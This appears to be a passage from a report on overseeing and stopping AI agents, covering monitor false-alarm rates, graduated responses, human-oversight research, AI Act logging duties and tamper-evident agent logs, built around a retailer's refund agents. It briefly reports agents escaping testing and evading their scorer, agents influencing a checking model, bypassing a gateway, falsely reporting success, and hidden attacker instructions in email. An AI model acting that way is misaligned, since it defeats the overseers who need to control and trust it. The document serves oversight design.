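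A second model can judge things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a customer's story fits the order, but an agent may try to influence the model that checks it. According to Perez, the OpenAI agents that escaped from testing in July 2026 also tried to evade their automated scorer. A second model is therefore more useful as one of several triggers than as the only safeguard.

Complaints are valuable because they can reveal problems the firm didn't anticipate. But customers who receive two refunds have little reason to complain, and people in distress may not know how. US bankers in the Wolters Kluwer survey ranked debt collection as the area where AI posed the greatest risk of harm to customers. Duffus and May recommend contracts that require vendors to pass on complaints pointing to a problem with the AI.

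People outside a firm need a contact address for reporting problems that someone reads at night and at weekends. Their reports can reveal what the firm's own monitoring has missed, as Hugging Face's detection of the OpenAI agents did.

### A thousand false alarms for one real case

At full load, the refund agents make about 1.7 million tool calls a day. Suppose one call in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful call but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. For every million calls, the monitor would raise one genuine alarm and about 1,000 false ones (999,999 × 0.001).

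The monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly, but only about one in 1,001 of its alarms is real. When harm is very rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are real cases, which is known as the base-rate problem.

If each alarm takes three minutes to check, 1,000 alarms a day take 50 hours of staff time, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would check about 143 alarms a day and see a real case about once a week. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9% of the time.

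The retailer could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss some real cases. The retailer could instead add a second check on the flagged actions. If that check clears 99% of the false alarms and wrongly clears one real case in ten, about 10 false alarms a day would remain, and roughly one in 12 of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Both checks might flag a €900 refund simply because it is large, even if the customer really did return a laptop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that monitoring agents requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

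Counting alarms over time helps when one fault affects many actions. A thousand false alarms a day is about 0.7 a minute. If they were independent, ten in one minute would happen by chance about once in 500 years. Real false alarms come in clusters, for example after a sale, so false bursts of that size would be far more common. A sudden burst is still much stronger evidence of a fault than a single alarm, but counting alarms would not reveal a single theft.

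Microsoft's monitors had a much lower share of false alarms than the monitor in this example, at 11.0% for generative AI services and 3.8% for other services. They probably did better because they measured failures across a whole service instead of judging individual actions. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that false alarms delayed the response to real incidents.

### Choosing a response to fit the evidence

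An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if the response to it is cheap. Suppose a harmful action would cost €10,000 and any of the responses below would prevent it. A response is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the response divided by €10,000. With some invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Response | Cost | Minimum probability that the alarm is real |
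|---|---|---|
| Slow down: hold the flagged refund for ten minutes | €0.10 | 0.001% |
| Require approval: a person checks the refund | €2 | 0.02% |
| Suspend one function: stop all 3,000 refunds due in the next ten minutes | €300 | 3% |
| Halt the whole system for the rest of the day | €5,000 | 50% |

A single alarm from the monitor has about a 0.1% chance of being real. That justifies holding the refund and asking a person to check it, but not suspending all refunds. If the second check also flags the refund, the probability rises to about 8%, which is enough to justify a ten-minute suspension. Staff can use that time to look for evidence that would justify a full halt.

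The retailer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an alert. For refunds, the software could automatically trigger a suspension after five minutes without an answer. A hospital's message-sorting system would need to alert a second group of nurses before any suspension.

Graduated responses don't suit every kind of harm. If an agent is about to send a customer database to a stranger, the gateway should block it at once. If the possible loss were €10 million, the formula would justify a full halt at a probability of 0.05%, so each of the 1,000 daily false alarms would stop the system. No business could operate with that many halts, so such a system needs a better monitor or an agent with fewer powers.

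### How well people oversee machines

In the example above, checking 1,000 flagged refunds costs €2,000 a day, and the one real case among them would cost €10,000. Human review therefore pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least one in five real cases. Evidence on human overseers suggests firms should not assume reviewers will catch that many.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. London police who used live facial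 recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. Judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased the number of people in detention. The power to override a system does not by itself improve decisions. Green also cites a more encouraging evaluation of a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

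Most of this research concerns systems that advise on one case at a time. Agents handle a much larger volume of work, and they often ask users to approve their actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper connects this to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Vigilance also fades when someone watches a process that rarely goes wrong.

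*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice a coding agent's mistakes. The 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes defective code that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. Participants readily spotted faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

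The sample was small and the setting artificial, but the same thing could easily happen to someone approving refunds. A reviewer who sees "policy check passed" beside a mistaken refund has little reason to look further. A reviewer's confidence is also poor evidence that they are paying attention. In interviews before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that several regular AI users had noticed their own lapses only after something went wrong.

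The experiment also supports the main reply to the critics, that better design can make oversight work. If people respond to failures they can see, designers should make them easier to spot. The refund screen could show any earlier refund for the same order and prompt the reviewer to explain why a second is due. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make users think at important moments and interfaces that help them catch up on what the agent has done. They also want employers to rotate overseers, keep their skills in use and train them to recognise fatigue. These ideas draw on decades of research into automation, but most still need testing with AI agents.

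*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who are experts in the subject, and can judge whether an output is right, from those trained to detect AI failures. Either may pass the decision to intervene to someone else. For example, an experienced refund clerk might recognise a bad payment and ask a system operator to stop the agents, provided the clerk can reach the operator quickly.

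Firms can limit how much they ask of overseers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests reviewing overall results for routine work, monitoring for exceptions, and requiring individual approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people. Kaptein and colleagues similarly want software to request approval selectively and show the reviewer the relevant history. They warn that an attacker could lead an agent to the approval step through a series of innocent-looking actions, so approval can't replace other controls.

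A firm can also measure whether its overseers succeed. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The retailer could add five invented bad refunds a day to each reviewer's queue. Over 20 working days, seven reviewers would see 700 of them, enough to show whether they catch more than one in five. This might also keep reviewers alert, since about one alarm in 29 would then deserve a closer look.

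Green would require government agencies to produce such evidence and obtain public approval before they use an algorithm. A private firm may not need public approval to automate refunds, but it should test its reviewers before relying on them.

### How often harmful AI systems are stopped

Perez studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Excluding 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. The models' initial classifications matched in 80% of these on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled some disagreements personally and resolved the rest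 with rules set in advance.

In 972 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm. For example, Perez classified a 2016 incident in a Californian shopping mall as no stop because the security robot carried on patrolling after it hit a small child, and the mall did not withdraw its robots until a few days later.

Of the 241 systems that were stopped, a technical cut-off stopped only 32 in real time. Private organisations withdrew 76, as Microsoft did when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or other infrastructure companies 34. Systems that acted with more autonomy were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that weren't agents, but the data don't show why.

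For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked what had been missing:

| Situation | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped the system but didn't | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority to use or require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 |

In the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal four times as often as technical. COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to predict reoffending, had a legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. Technical gaps were more common than legal ones for agentic systems (30 to 5) and physical harms (51 to 13).

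The legal majority depends heavily on one classification rule. The rule treated the missing element as legal whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread through online platforms, such as deepfakes. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. That is an extreme assumption, because many of them would probably count as legal even without the rule. Perez's own test changed only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement, and the share fell to 68%. The finding that 80% of incidents involved no stop doesn't depend on this rule.

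The database collects things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include stops that quietly prevented harm, and the true rate of successful stops is probably higher. The models also disagreed in 273 of the 972 cases about whether a stop had been available but unused or merely possible. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed and found that 5 needed correction, so a firm that uses one model to check another should expect some shared mistakes.

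### Who may stop the system

Duffus and May want firms to give a named person the authority to take a failing system offline. The firm should also decide in advance what triggers a shutdown and who explains the failure to the regulator. They argue that decisions tend to stall when a committee shares responsibility, which is a serious problem if a system can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone sees the pattern. The named person needs deputies because a fault may appear at any hour.

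More people should have the authority to make smaller stops. Any trained employee on duty could hold a refund or order a short pause in payments, because a mistake would do little harm. Only the named owner or a deputy should be able to halt the whole system for the day.

A manager with sales targets has an interest in keeping the system running, so they should not be able to overrule a stop alone. Lifting a stop early should require a second person who has no such interest and who records the reasons. In a hospital, the senior clinician might need the power to restore a system immediately if patients are at greater risk without it.

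Duffus and May observe that a kill switch exists only on paper if managers won't use it for fear of stopping essential work. An owner with formal authority to stop the system therefore has more real power to do so when there is a tested fallback.

An owner without that power may become the person who takes the blame. Researchers Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", a term Perez discusses in connection with human oversight.

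Staff who stop a system also need protection when the alarm turns out to be false. If the retailer suspends refunds whenever an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, about eleven of every twelve suspensions will be false alarms, even though each was the right decision. If managers punish staff for these false alarms, staff will wait for more certainty and act too late.

Existing laws offer little help to an employee who stops a system because, as Perez describes them, they protect people who report a danger. California and Connecticut prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. These laws would not obviously protect a night supervisor who halted the refund agents because of a false alarm.

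The retailer could promise in its own rules not to discipline anyone for stopping the system if the evidence available at the time justified it. Railways have a similar rule, under which using an emergency control is an offence only if the person had no reasonable cause. The retailer should also review decisions to let the system run, since in 340 of Perez's incidents someone could have stopped the system and didn't.

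## What regulators require to be recorded

Anyone reviewing a decision to stop a system or let it run depends on what the system recorded at the time. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log their own operation but largely leaves open what the logs must contain. Rules for trading, machinery and vehicles are more specific.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

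- identifying situations that may make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The vendor of a credit-scoring system might therefore log each application's inputs and score, and the model version. The lender could see from these logs that rejections in one district had doubled. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, suggests that a log of every output can serve all three purposes. It also recommends recording which data and training run produced the model, so that engineers can trace a fault to its origin.

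Article 12 requires the vendor to build logging into the system but does not expressly require the lender to switch it on. The lender must follow the instructions for use, so the vendor should include a requirement to switch logging on in those instructions.

The Act gives a minimum list of contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. These systems must be able to record:

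- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

This list would help someone investigate a wrongful arrest, because it includes the image and the names of the people who checked it. But it omits how closely the faces matched, which version of the software ran and what the reviewers concluded. It also doesn't cover images that produced no match, so it would do little to explain why the system missed someone.

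### Keeping the logs and monitoring after sale

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (*Article 19* for providers, as published by activeMind.legal, and Article 26(6) for deployers, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). Other laws, especially privacy law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so a bank may have to keep them much longer.

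When several firms run a system, the words "under their control" limit which logs each firm must keep. If the vendor hosts the scoring software, it may hold the model's logs while the lender holds the record of what its staff did with each score. Neither has to obtain the other's logs, so their contract should state who keeps which records.

Six months is a short time to keep logs of decisions that people may challenge later. A loan applicant rejected in January might not complain until September. If complaints often arrive after six months, the lender would struggle to justify that period as "appropriate", but the Act leaves the judgment to the firms. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on sale, so the documentation could still exist after the logs have been deleted.

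The European Union's 2026 amendment left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but it gave the AI Office the power to order a firm to retain all the data needed to assess the compliance of systems the office supervises. The office can impose penalties up to five years after an infringement ends. A retention order can't recover logs the firm has already deleted, so the office would have to issue it early.

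The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. For example, a vendor whose scoring system receives results from another firm's fraud detector might find that an update to the detector had changed who got loans.

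The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the plan, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead. That deadline is three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring.

### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 does not list the events that an ordinary high-risk system has to log. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in companies' compliance and treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. These choices are sensible, but they are the researchers' interpretation. A lender that left out the operator's identity would fail this check but might not be breaking the law.

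The Act also doesn't specify how much content a log must keep. A lender's log might contain the whole loan application or only its reference number. The reference number is enough if the lender preserves the application exactly as the model received it, but not if staff later correct the applicant's income in the same file. For biometric systems, the Act requires logs to include input data only for matches, which suggests legislators did not expect every log to contain all the input data.

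Article 12 does not mention the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If an agent wrote that it planned to split a payment to avoid a limit, that text would help identify a risk, which is one of the purposes of logging. But reasoning is not obviously an "event", and it can be an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer. The AI company may also give the deployer only a summary of it, or nothing. A cautious firm could keep whatever reasoning it receives for actions that move money or set off an alarm, and treat it as a lead for investigators rather than as proof.

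Whether a firm may log only a sample of events is also unclear. Driouich and colleagues treat sampling by itself as a compliance gap. For biometric systems, the list of required records supports their view, since it refers to "each use". For other systems, Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a firm could argue that a sample is enough for routine operations. That argument is weak for decisions about individuals. If a lender logged one application in a hundred, a rejected applicant would have a 99% chance of finding no record.

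The official guidance that could answer these questions isn't ready. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Guidance on what firms with such systems must do will follow.

### The standard for AI logs

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, should fill some of the gaps. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, a shared description of what log entries contain and how they relate. Firms are meant to use the standard with a risk management system, which suggests that which events they log will still depend partly on how they assess their own risks.

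National standards bodies voted on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* between November 2025 and February 2026. The standard has since reached its final draft, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the European version at the same stage on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. An older entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, forecast publication in Europe for 14 June 2027. That would give providers of credit-scoring systems less than six months to apply the standard before Article 12 takes effect, though it may be published earlier now that it has reached its final draft.

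The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Either standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, not as soon as it is published.

### More exact rules in other sectors

Several sector laws specify what to record and for how long:

| Area | What to record | How long |
|---|---|---|
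| High-frequency trading (EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589) | Details of every order submitted, with later changes, cancellations and executions | 5 years from submission |
| Safety software in machines (EU Regulation 2023/1230) | Interventions, and each version of the safety software uploaded after sale | 5 years from the upload |
| Machines with self-evolving behaviour (same regulation) | Data on the safety system's decisions | 1 year from collection |
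| Automated lane keeping in cars (UN Regulation 157) | Switching on and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and serious failures | Depends on national law; a full recorder overwrites its oldest data |
| Driverless cars in California | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | 3 years |
| Medical devices (EU Regulation 2017/745) | Data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime | Technical documentation for 10 years after the last sale, or 15 for implants |

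Trading firms must also record every material change to their algorithms, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time so that investigators can put orders from different firms in sequence. An agent's operator rarely needs that precision, but if the clocks of the retailer and the payment company differ by a minute, nobody can tell whether a refund went out before or after a stop.

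The machinery rules apply from January 2027, almost eleven months before Article 12 applies to credit scoring. They allow the records to be used only to show that the machine complies, when an authority makes a reasoned request. This may reassure manufacturers that worry about disclosing how their software works, but it makes the records less useful to an injured worker who wants to know what happened.

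The recorder for automated lane keeping is a good model for AI agents because its designers began with what investigators need to know after a crash, which is whether the car or the human was driving. The recorder therefore stores each handover with the time and, where appropriate, the reason, and doesn't need hours of video. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version for each event.

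Medical device law focuses on analysing data, and its wording closely resembles Article 72 of the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, even if none is serious on its own. Article 72 has no such requirement. A similar rule for the refund agents would cover a rise in repeated payments from 1% to 5%, even though each payment is small.

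### What to record about an agent

Legislators did not write any of these rules with AI agents in mind, so most of the specific advice on agents comes from researchers and voluntary guidance. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, for example, recommends giving agents their own identities and defining when a person must approve an action.

Surapani and colleagues propose tracing an agent's authority through five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tools. They distinguish this chain of delegation from provenance, the record of where information came from. For example, a refund agent might be authorised by the retailer to make a payment but take the instruction to pay from text an attacker hid in an email. The delegation record would look normal, but the provenance record would lead investigators to the email.

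*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, where a person checked the work, how they corrected misunderstandings and who owned the final decision. One of its examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A log of the chat would show the wrong answer but not who was responsible for keeping the chatbot's answers consistent with the airline's policy.

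Firms also need evidence that their overseers could act. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should prompt them to intervene and whom they contact next. Buscemi and colleagues would also check that the system records its actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs, although Article 12 does not expressly require logs to be tamper-evident.

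### Why a complete log may not settle the facts

A log can satisfy the recording duty and still be unable to answer the question an investigator has to decide, as Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. The argument covers yes-or-no questions about specific events. Janssen gives four examples:

- Did protected data leave a controlled environment?
- Could a person have intervened?
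- Did information cross a barrier inside the firm?
- Was an agent's authority valid when the agent used it?

A record is enough to answer such a question if some procedure can always find the right answer from the record alone. No procedure can do this if two histories would leave identical records but require different answers.

Suppose a bank has two agents. One is allowed to read confidential files about a takeover, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log records that the first agent read a file at 10:00 and the second sent a message at 10:05, both with permission. These entries would be the same whether the message repeated the confidential file or a newspaper article, so even a perfectly preserved log might not let the bank show whether confidential information reached the trading desk.

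Janssen concludes that the record must also connect each event to the relevant legal category, for example by marking the file as confidential and the trading desk as a place that must not receive its contents. Without these categories, an investigator would know where the message came from but not whether the information was confidential. Janssen also concludes that the record must contain the relation on which the answer depends, in this case whether the message drew on the file. Without that relation, the record shows only that both events happened.

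Firms can leave some of the classification until later, but they have to record authority and timing as events happen. Real logs often contain more than the bare entries in these examples. If the bank kept the full text of the file and the message, an investigator could compare them and classify the information afterwards. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if firms' records already contain the necessary information. But message text, however complete, cannot establish whether a permission was still valid at 10:05 or who was on duty then.

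The two additions are also not sufficient. Someone might apply the wrong label or falsify the record, and an employee could carry information from one screen to another without leaving a trace. The criterion also doesn't cover statistical questions, such as whether a credit-scoring system discriminates. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from a bare log, a log with provenance and a fully labelled record. The July 2026 report contains no results, so the case for the criterion still rests on logic and examples.

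Article 12 does not expressly require such labels or links. But a provider or deployer will struggle to prove that the human oversight Article 14 requires worked if it cannot show whether a person was able to intervene.

### Testing the record of one refund

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the Act's logging duties would not apply to it. The retailer can still use one wrongly paid refund to check whether its own records are good enough.

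Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. On day 41 a customer asks for a €60 refund, and the agent pays it. The log reads "refund of €60 sent, 14:02:07, permitted". At least three things could explain that entry. An employee may have changed the policy to 45 days by mistake, a supervisor may have approved an exception, or the agent may have miscounted the days. Responsibility would lie in a different place in each case.

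This is about the least the retailer would need to record, in addition to the order, amount and time:

| Question | What to record | Entry for this refund |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The agent's identity and the request it was handling; the permission used, its limits, who granted it and whether it was still valid; any approval of this refund | Agent 17, acting on the customer's message; standing permission for refunds up to €100, granted by the head of customer service and valid at 14:02:07; no individual approval |
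| Under which policy? | The policy version in force and who approved it; the policy text and order details sent to the model | Version 8, with a 30-day limit; the text included the correct delivery date |
| Which model and software? | The exact versions of the model, the agent program and its instructions | Three version numbers |
| Could anyone have intervened? | When the payment became final; when an alert arrived; who on duty could cancel the payment; whether the cancel control was working | Final at 14:12:07; alert at 14:03:00; one supervisor on duty; control working |

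These entries rule out a policy change or an approved exception as the cause. The agent had the right policy and date but still paid the refund, so the fault lies in the model or in the agent program's checks. The head of customer service authorised refunds of this size in general, but nobody approved this one.

The payment company held the refund for ten minutes. If a cancellation takes up to 30 seconds to reach the company, the supervisor had 8 minutes and 37 seconds to act, from 14:03:00 to 14:11:37. Without the hold, the payment might have become final within a second, and a person could have prevented it only if refunds had required approval in advance.

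Even so, the record does not prove that the supervisor should have caught the mistake. If 20 other alerts were waiting, eight minutes may not have been enough. The retailer could record the length of the queue, but someone would still have to judge whether the supervisor had a fair chance.

Some of these fields are easy to lose. A retailer may request a model by a general name that the AI company later points to a newer version, so the log has to store the exact version used. A permissions database often holds only the current limits, so raising a limit from €50 to €100 can erase the record of the old one. Staff rotas may disappear after a few weeks. The payment company supplies the time when the payment became final, so both firms need to attach the same task number to their records.

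To find such gaps before a dispute arises, the retailer could have someone who had no part in the work take ten past refunds each quarter and try to answer the four questions from the records alone. If that person has to ask a colleague who was on duty that night, the retailer knows which field to add.

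## Building logs that regulators can rely on

Once the retailer knows which fields it needs, it has to capture them for every refund, keep them for months and be able to show that nobody has changed them. Each refund passes through several firms' systems, and the model may take a different route each time, so the fields are useful only if something links those that belong to the same refund.

### One refund, entry by entry

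Take the €60 refund for the broken kettle on order 4471. When the agent program opens the case, the gateway issues a task identifier, and every component attaches it to whatever it records. Each entry also has its own number and the number of the entry that led to it:

| Entry | Follows from | What happened | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | The customer's message arrives | Agent program |
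| 2 | 1 | The model receives the message and outputs a request to look up the order | Agent program |
| 3 | 2 | The order system returns the order | Gateway |
| 4 | 3 | The model receives the order and outputs a request to refund €60 | Agent program |
| 5 | 4 | The refund is under the €100 limit, so no person has to approve it | Gateway |
| 6 | 5 | The gateway sends the payment request and receives a reference number | Gateway |

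Further entries cover the change to the order record and the email.

If the agent program misplaced a decimal point and turned €60 into €600, only a comparison of entries 4 and 6 would reveal it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, therefore store the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. Their format has six more fields: the policy check, any human approval, the effects, the information the agent drew on, the software versions and the chain of delegation. They recommend that the approver digitally sign the specific action, which would stop anyone from adding a name afterwards.

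The components send their entries to a collector, a program that gathers records and forwards them to storage. The collector should remove secrets first, because a log of tool calls can otherwise contain the payment key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested this in a recorder for agent runs. After repairs to its rules, the recorder removed all 14 kinds of credential planted in the test data and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged.

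Separate fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of their design, since a mature logging product would do better than plain text.

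A regulator who asks about order 4471 needs the log entries, an explanation of their fields and a way to check that the entries are genuine. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed an export that an outsider could verify with standard tools, though no independent verifier has tried it yet. The recorder that produces this export can also replay a task by feeding the stored model outputs back to the agent program instead of calling the model. For the refund wrongly paid on day 41, a replay would show whether the program's checks let the same request through every time. In tests, only two of ten workloads that used tools replayed to the end, because the recorder didn't yet supply the stored tool responses.

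### A common vocabulary, still in development

If the agent program logs a field as "model" and the gateway logs it as "engine", somebody has to translate before the entries can be combined. OpenTelemetry is writing a shared vocabulary for generative AI. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a model call as covering one request to a model that results in a response or a request for a tool call. The span's name combines the operation and the model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends this to agents, and OpenTelemetry has further conventions for particular suppliers and for the Model Context Protocol.

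OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for generative AI keeps changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search that uses only the new name will miss older entries. Later versions added tool definitions, retrieval steps and workflows. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that they still had the status "Development" and no official release there on 21 August.

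Using the conventions is still better than inventing private field names. But a firm can't rename fields in a sealed log without breaking the seal, so each entry should include the version of the conventions it follows, and the firm should keep a table that translates between versions.

The conventions describe what to record but not how to protect it afterwards. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident, so an administrator could change or delete an entry undetected. This is a minor problem for a developer looking for a bug but a serious one if the retailer is defending itself with its own log.

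### Why the gateway should keep the record

The agent program's log comes from the software under investigation, so a fault or an attacker that makes the program pay false refunds may also stop it from logging them. The gateway runs on separate machines, and every refund has to pass through it.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that runs where the agent has no credentials. The gateway records each decision in a protected log before it permits or refuses the call. Every tool call must include the identifier of the user's latest verified message, so the log shows whose request the agent was serving, even if the model read a document containing text written by an attacker. The log includes refusals, which are worth keeping because a run of them can be the earliest sign that an agent has gone wrong.

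A recorder that relies on the agent's reports gives weaker evidence. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents such a recorder for agents on personal computers. The agent runs a command elsewhere and then submits a summary. The recorder checks the summary's form but not whether the output it refers to exists, so an agent that falsely reported success would leave an entry that looked normal. By default, the recorder also does not log actions it refuses because the agent lacks permission.

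The gateway's advantage disappears if the agent can bypass it. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools for running commands and reaching the web still switched on. The models used those tools and never called the gateway, so it had nothing to record. The retailer has to remove such tools and block other network routes before it can treat the gateway's log as complete.

Even then, a log entry may not prove that the action happened. Kodathala's gateway normally returns only a verdict, and other software carries out the action, so an entry marked "permitted" doesn't show that a refund was paid. A gateway that forwards the call itself can also record the reply. But if the payment company holds refunds for ten minutes, only that company's records show which ones went out.

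### What the provider and the deployer can't see

The AI company and the retailer each hold part of the story:

| | AI company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Can record | The text sent to the model, its full output, the exact model version, the filter settings | Its own instructions, tool calls, approvals, results and complaints |
| Can't see | Whether the gateway permitted the request, who approved it, whether the customer got the money | Reasoning the AI company withholds, unannounced changes to filters, the same fault at other customers |

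Bergmann explains in *What is a reasoning model?* that some models summarise or hide their reasoning, so the retailer may not have all of it. The AI company's record has more gaps if the retailer switches between suppliers, because the company sees only the steps its own model handled. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the same limit in the large cloud companies' tracing services, each of which mainly observes models running on its own platform.

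Neither firm needs the other's whole log. If the AI company returns a request number with every response and the retailer stores it, an investigator can match the two records. For work passed between agents, Bindschaedler and colleagues add a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint. The refund agent would send the courier's agent a hash of its own log entry, and the courier's log would store it. If the retailer later altered its entry to hide what it had asked for, the entry would no longer match the hash in the courier's log.

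The arrangement works only if both firms still have their records when someone asks for them. A contract that lets the AI company delete its logs after 30 days leaves the retailer with a request number that no longer matches any record.

### How much there is to store

The refund task produces about ten entries. Suppose a larger company runs a million tasks a day, with 40 steps in each and 8 kilobytes of data per step:

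1,000,000 × 40 × 8 KB = 320 GB a day

Over six months, the minimum period in the EU AI Act, that comes to about 59 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing it costs about $1,200 a month. If the model costs just one cent per task, the company spends $10,000 a day running it, so the price of plain storage is a poor reason to discard records. Databases that people can search quickly cost much more, however, and holding so much personal data creates legal risks.

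Most of the 8 kilobytes is text. Agent programs usually resend the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a simple log stores the customer's first message many times. A better design stores each piece of text once and puts only its hash in the entries. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, an entry without the text took 512 bytes. At that size, the entries for the company's 40 million daily steps take up about 20 gigabytes a day, or 3.7 terabytes over six months.

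*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) also uses hashes in place of confidential documents. If someone later produces the document, the hash proves that the agent read exactly that version, but nobody can recover the document from the hash alone.

### Choosing which traces to keep

Software teams often save money by keeping only a random 1% of traces. This works well for measuring common events. If a system handles a million tasks a day, a sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate a 5% rate of repeated refunds to within about half a percentage point.

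Random sampling works badly for rare harm, because a 1% sample loses 99% of the harmful tasks. If ten tasks a day are harmful, the sample will contain none of them on about nine days out of ten. Sampling individual steps is worse, since almost no task would keep all 40 of its log entries. At any sampling rate, the system has to keep or discard all of a task's entries together.

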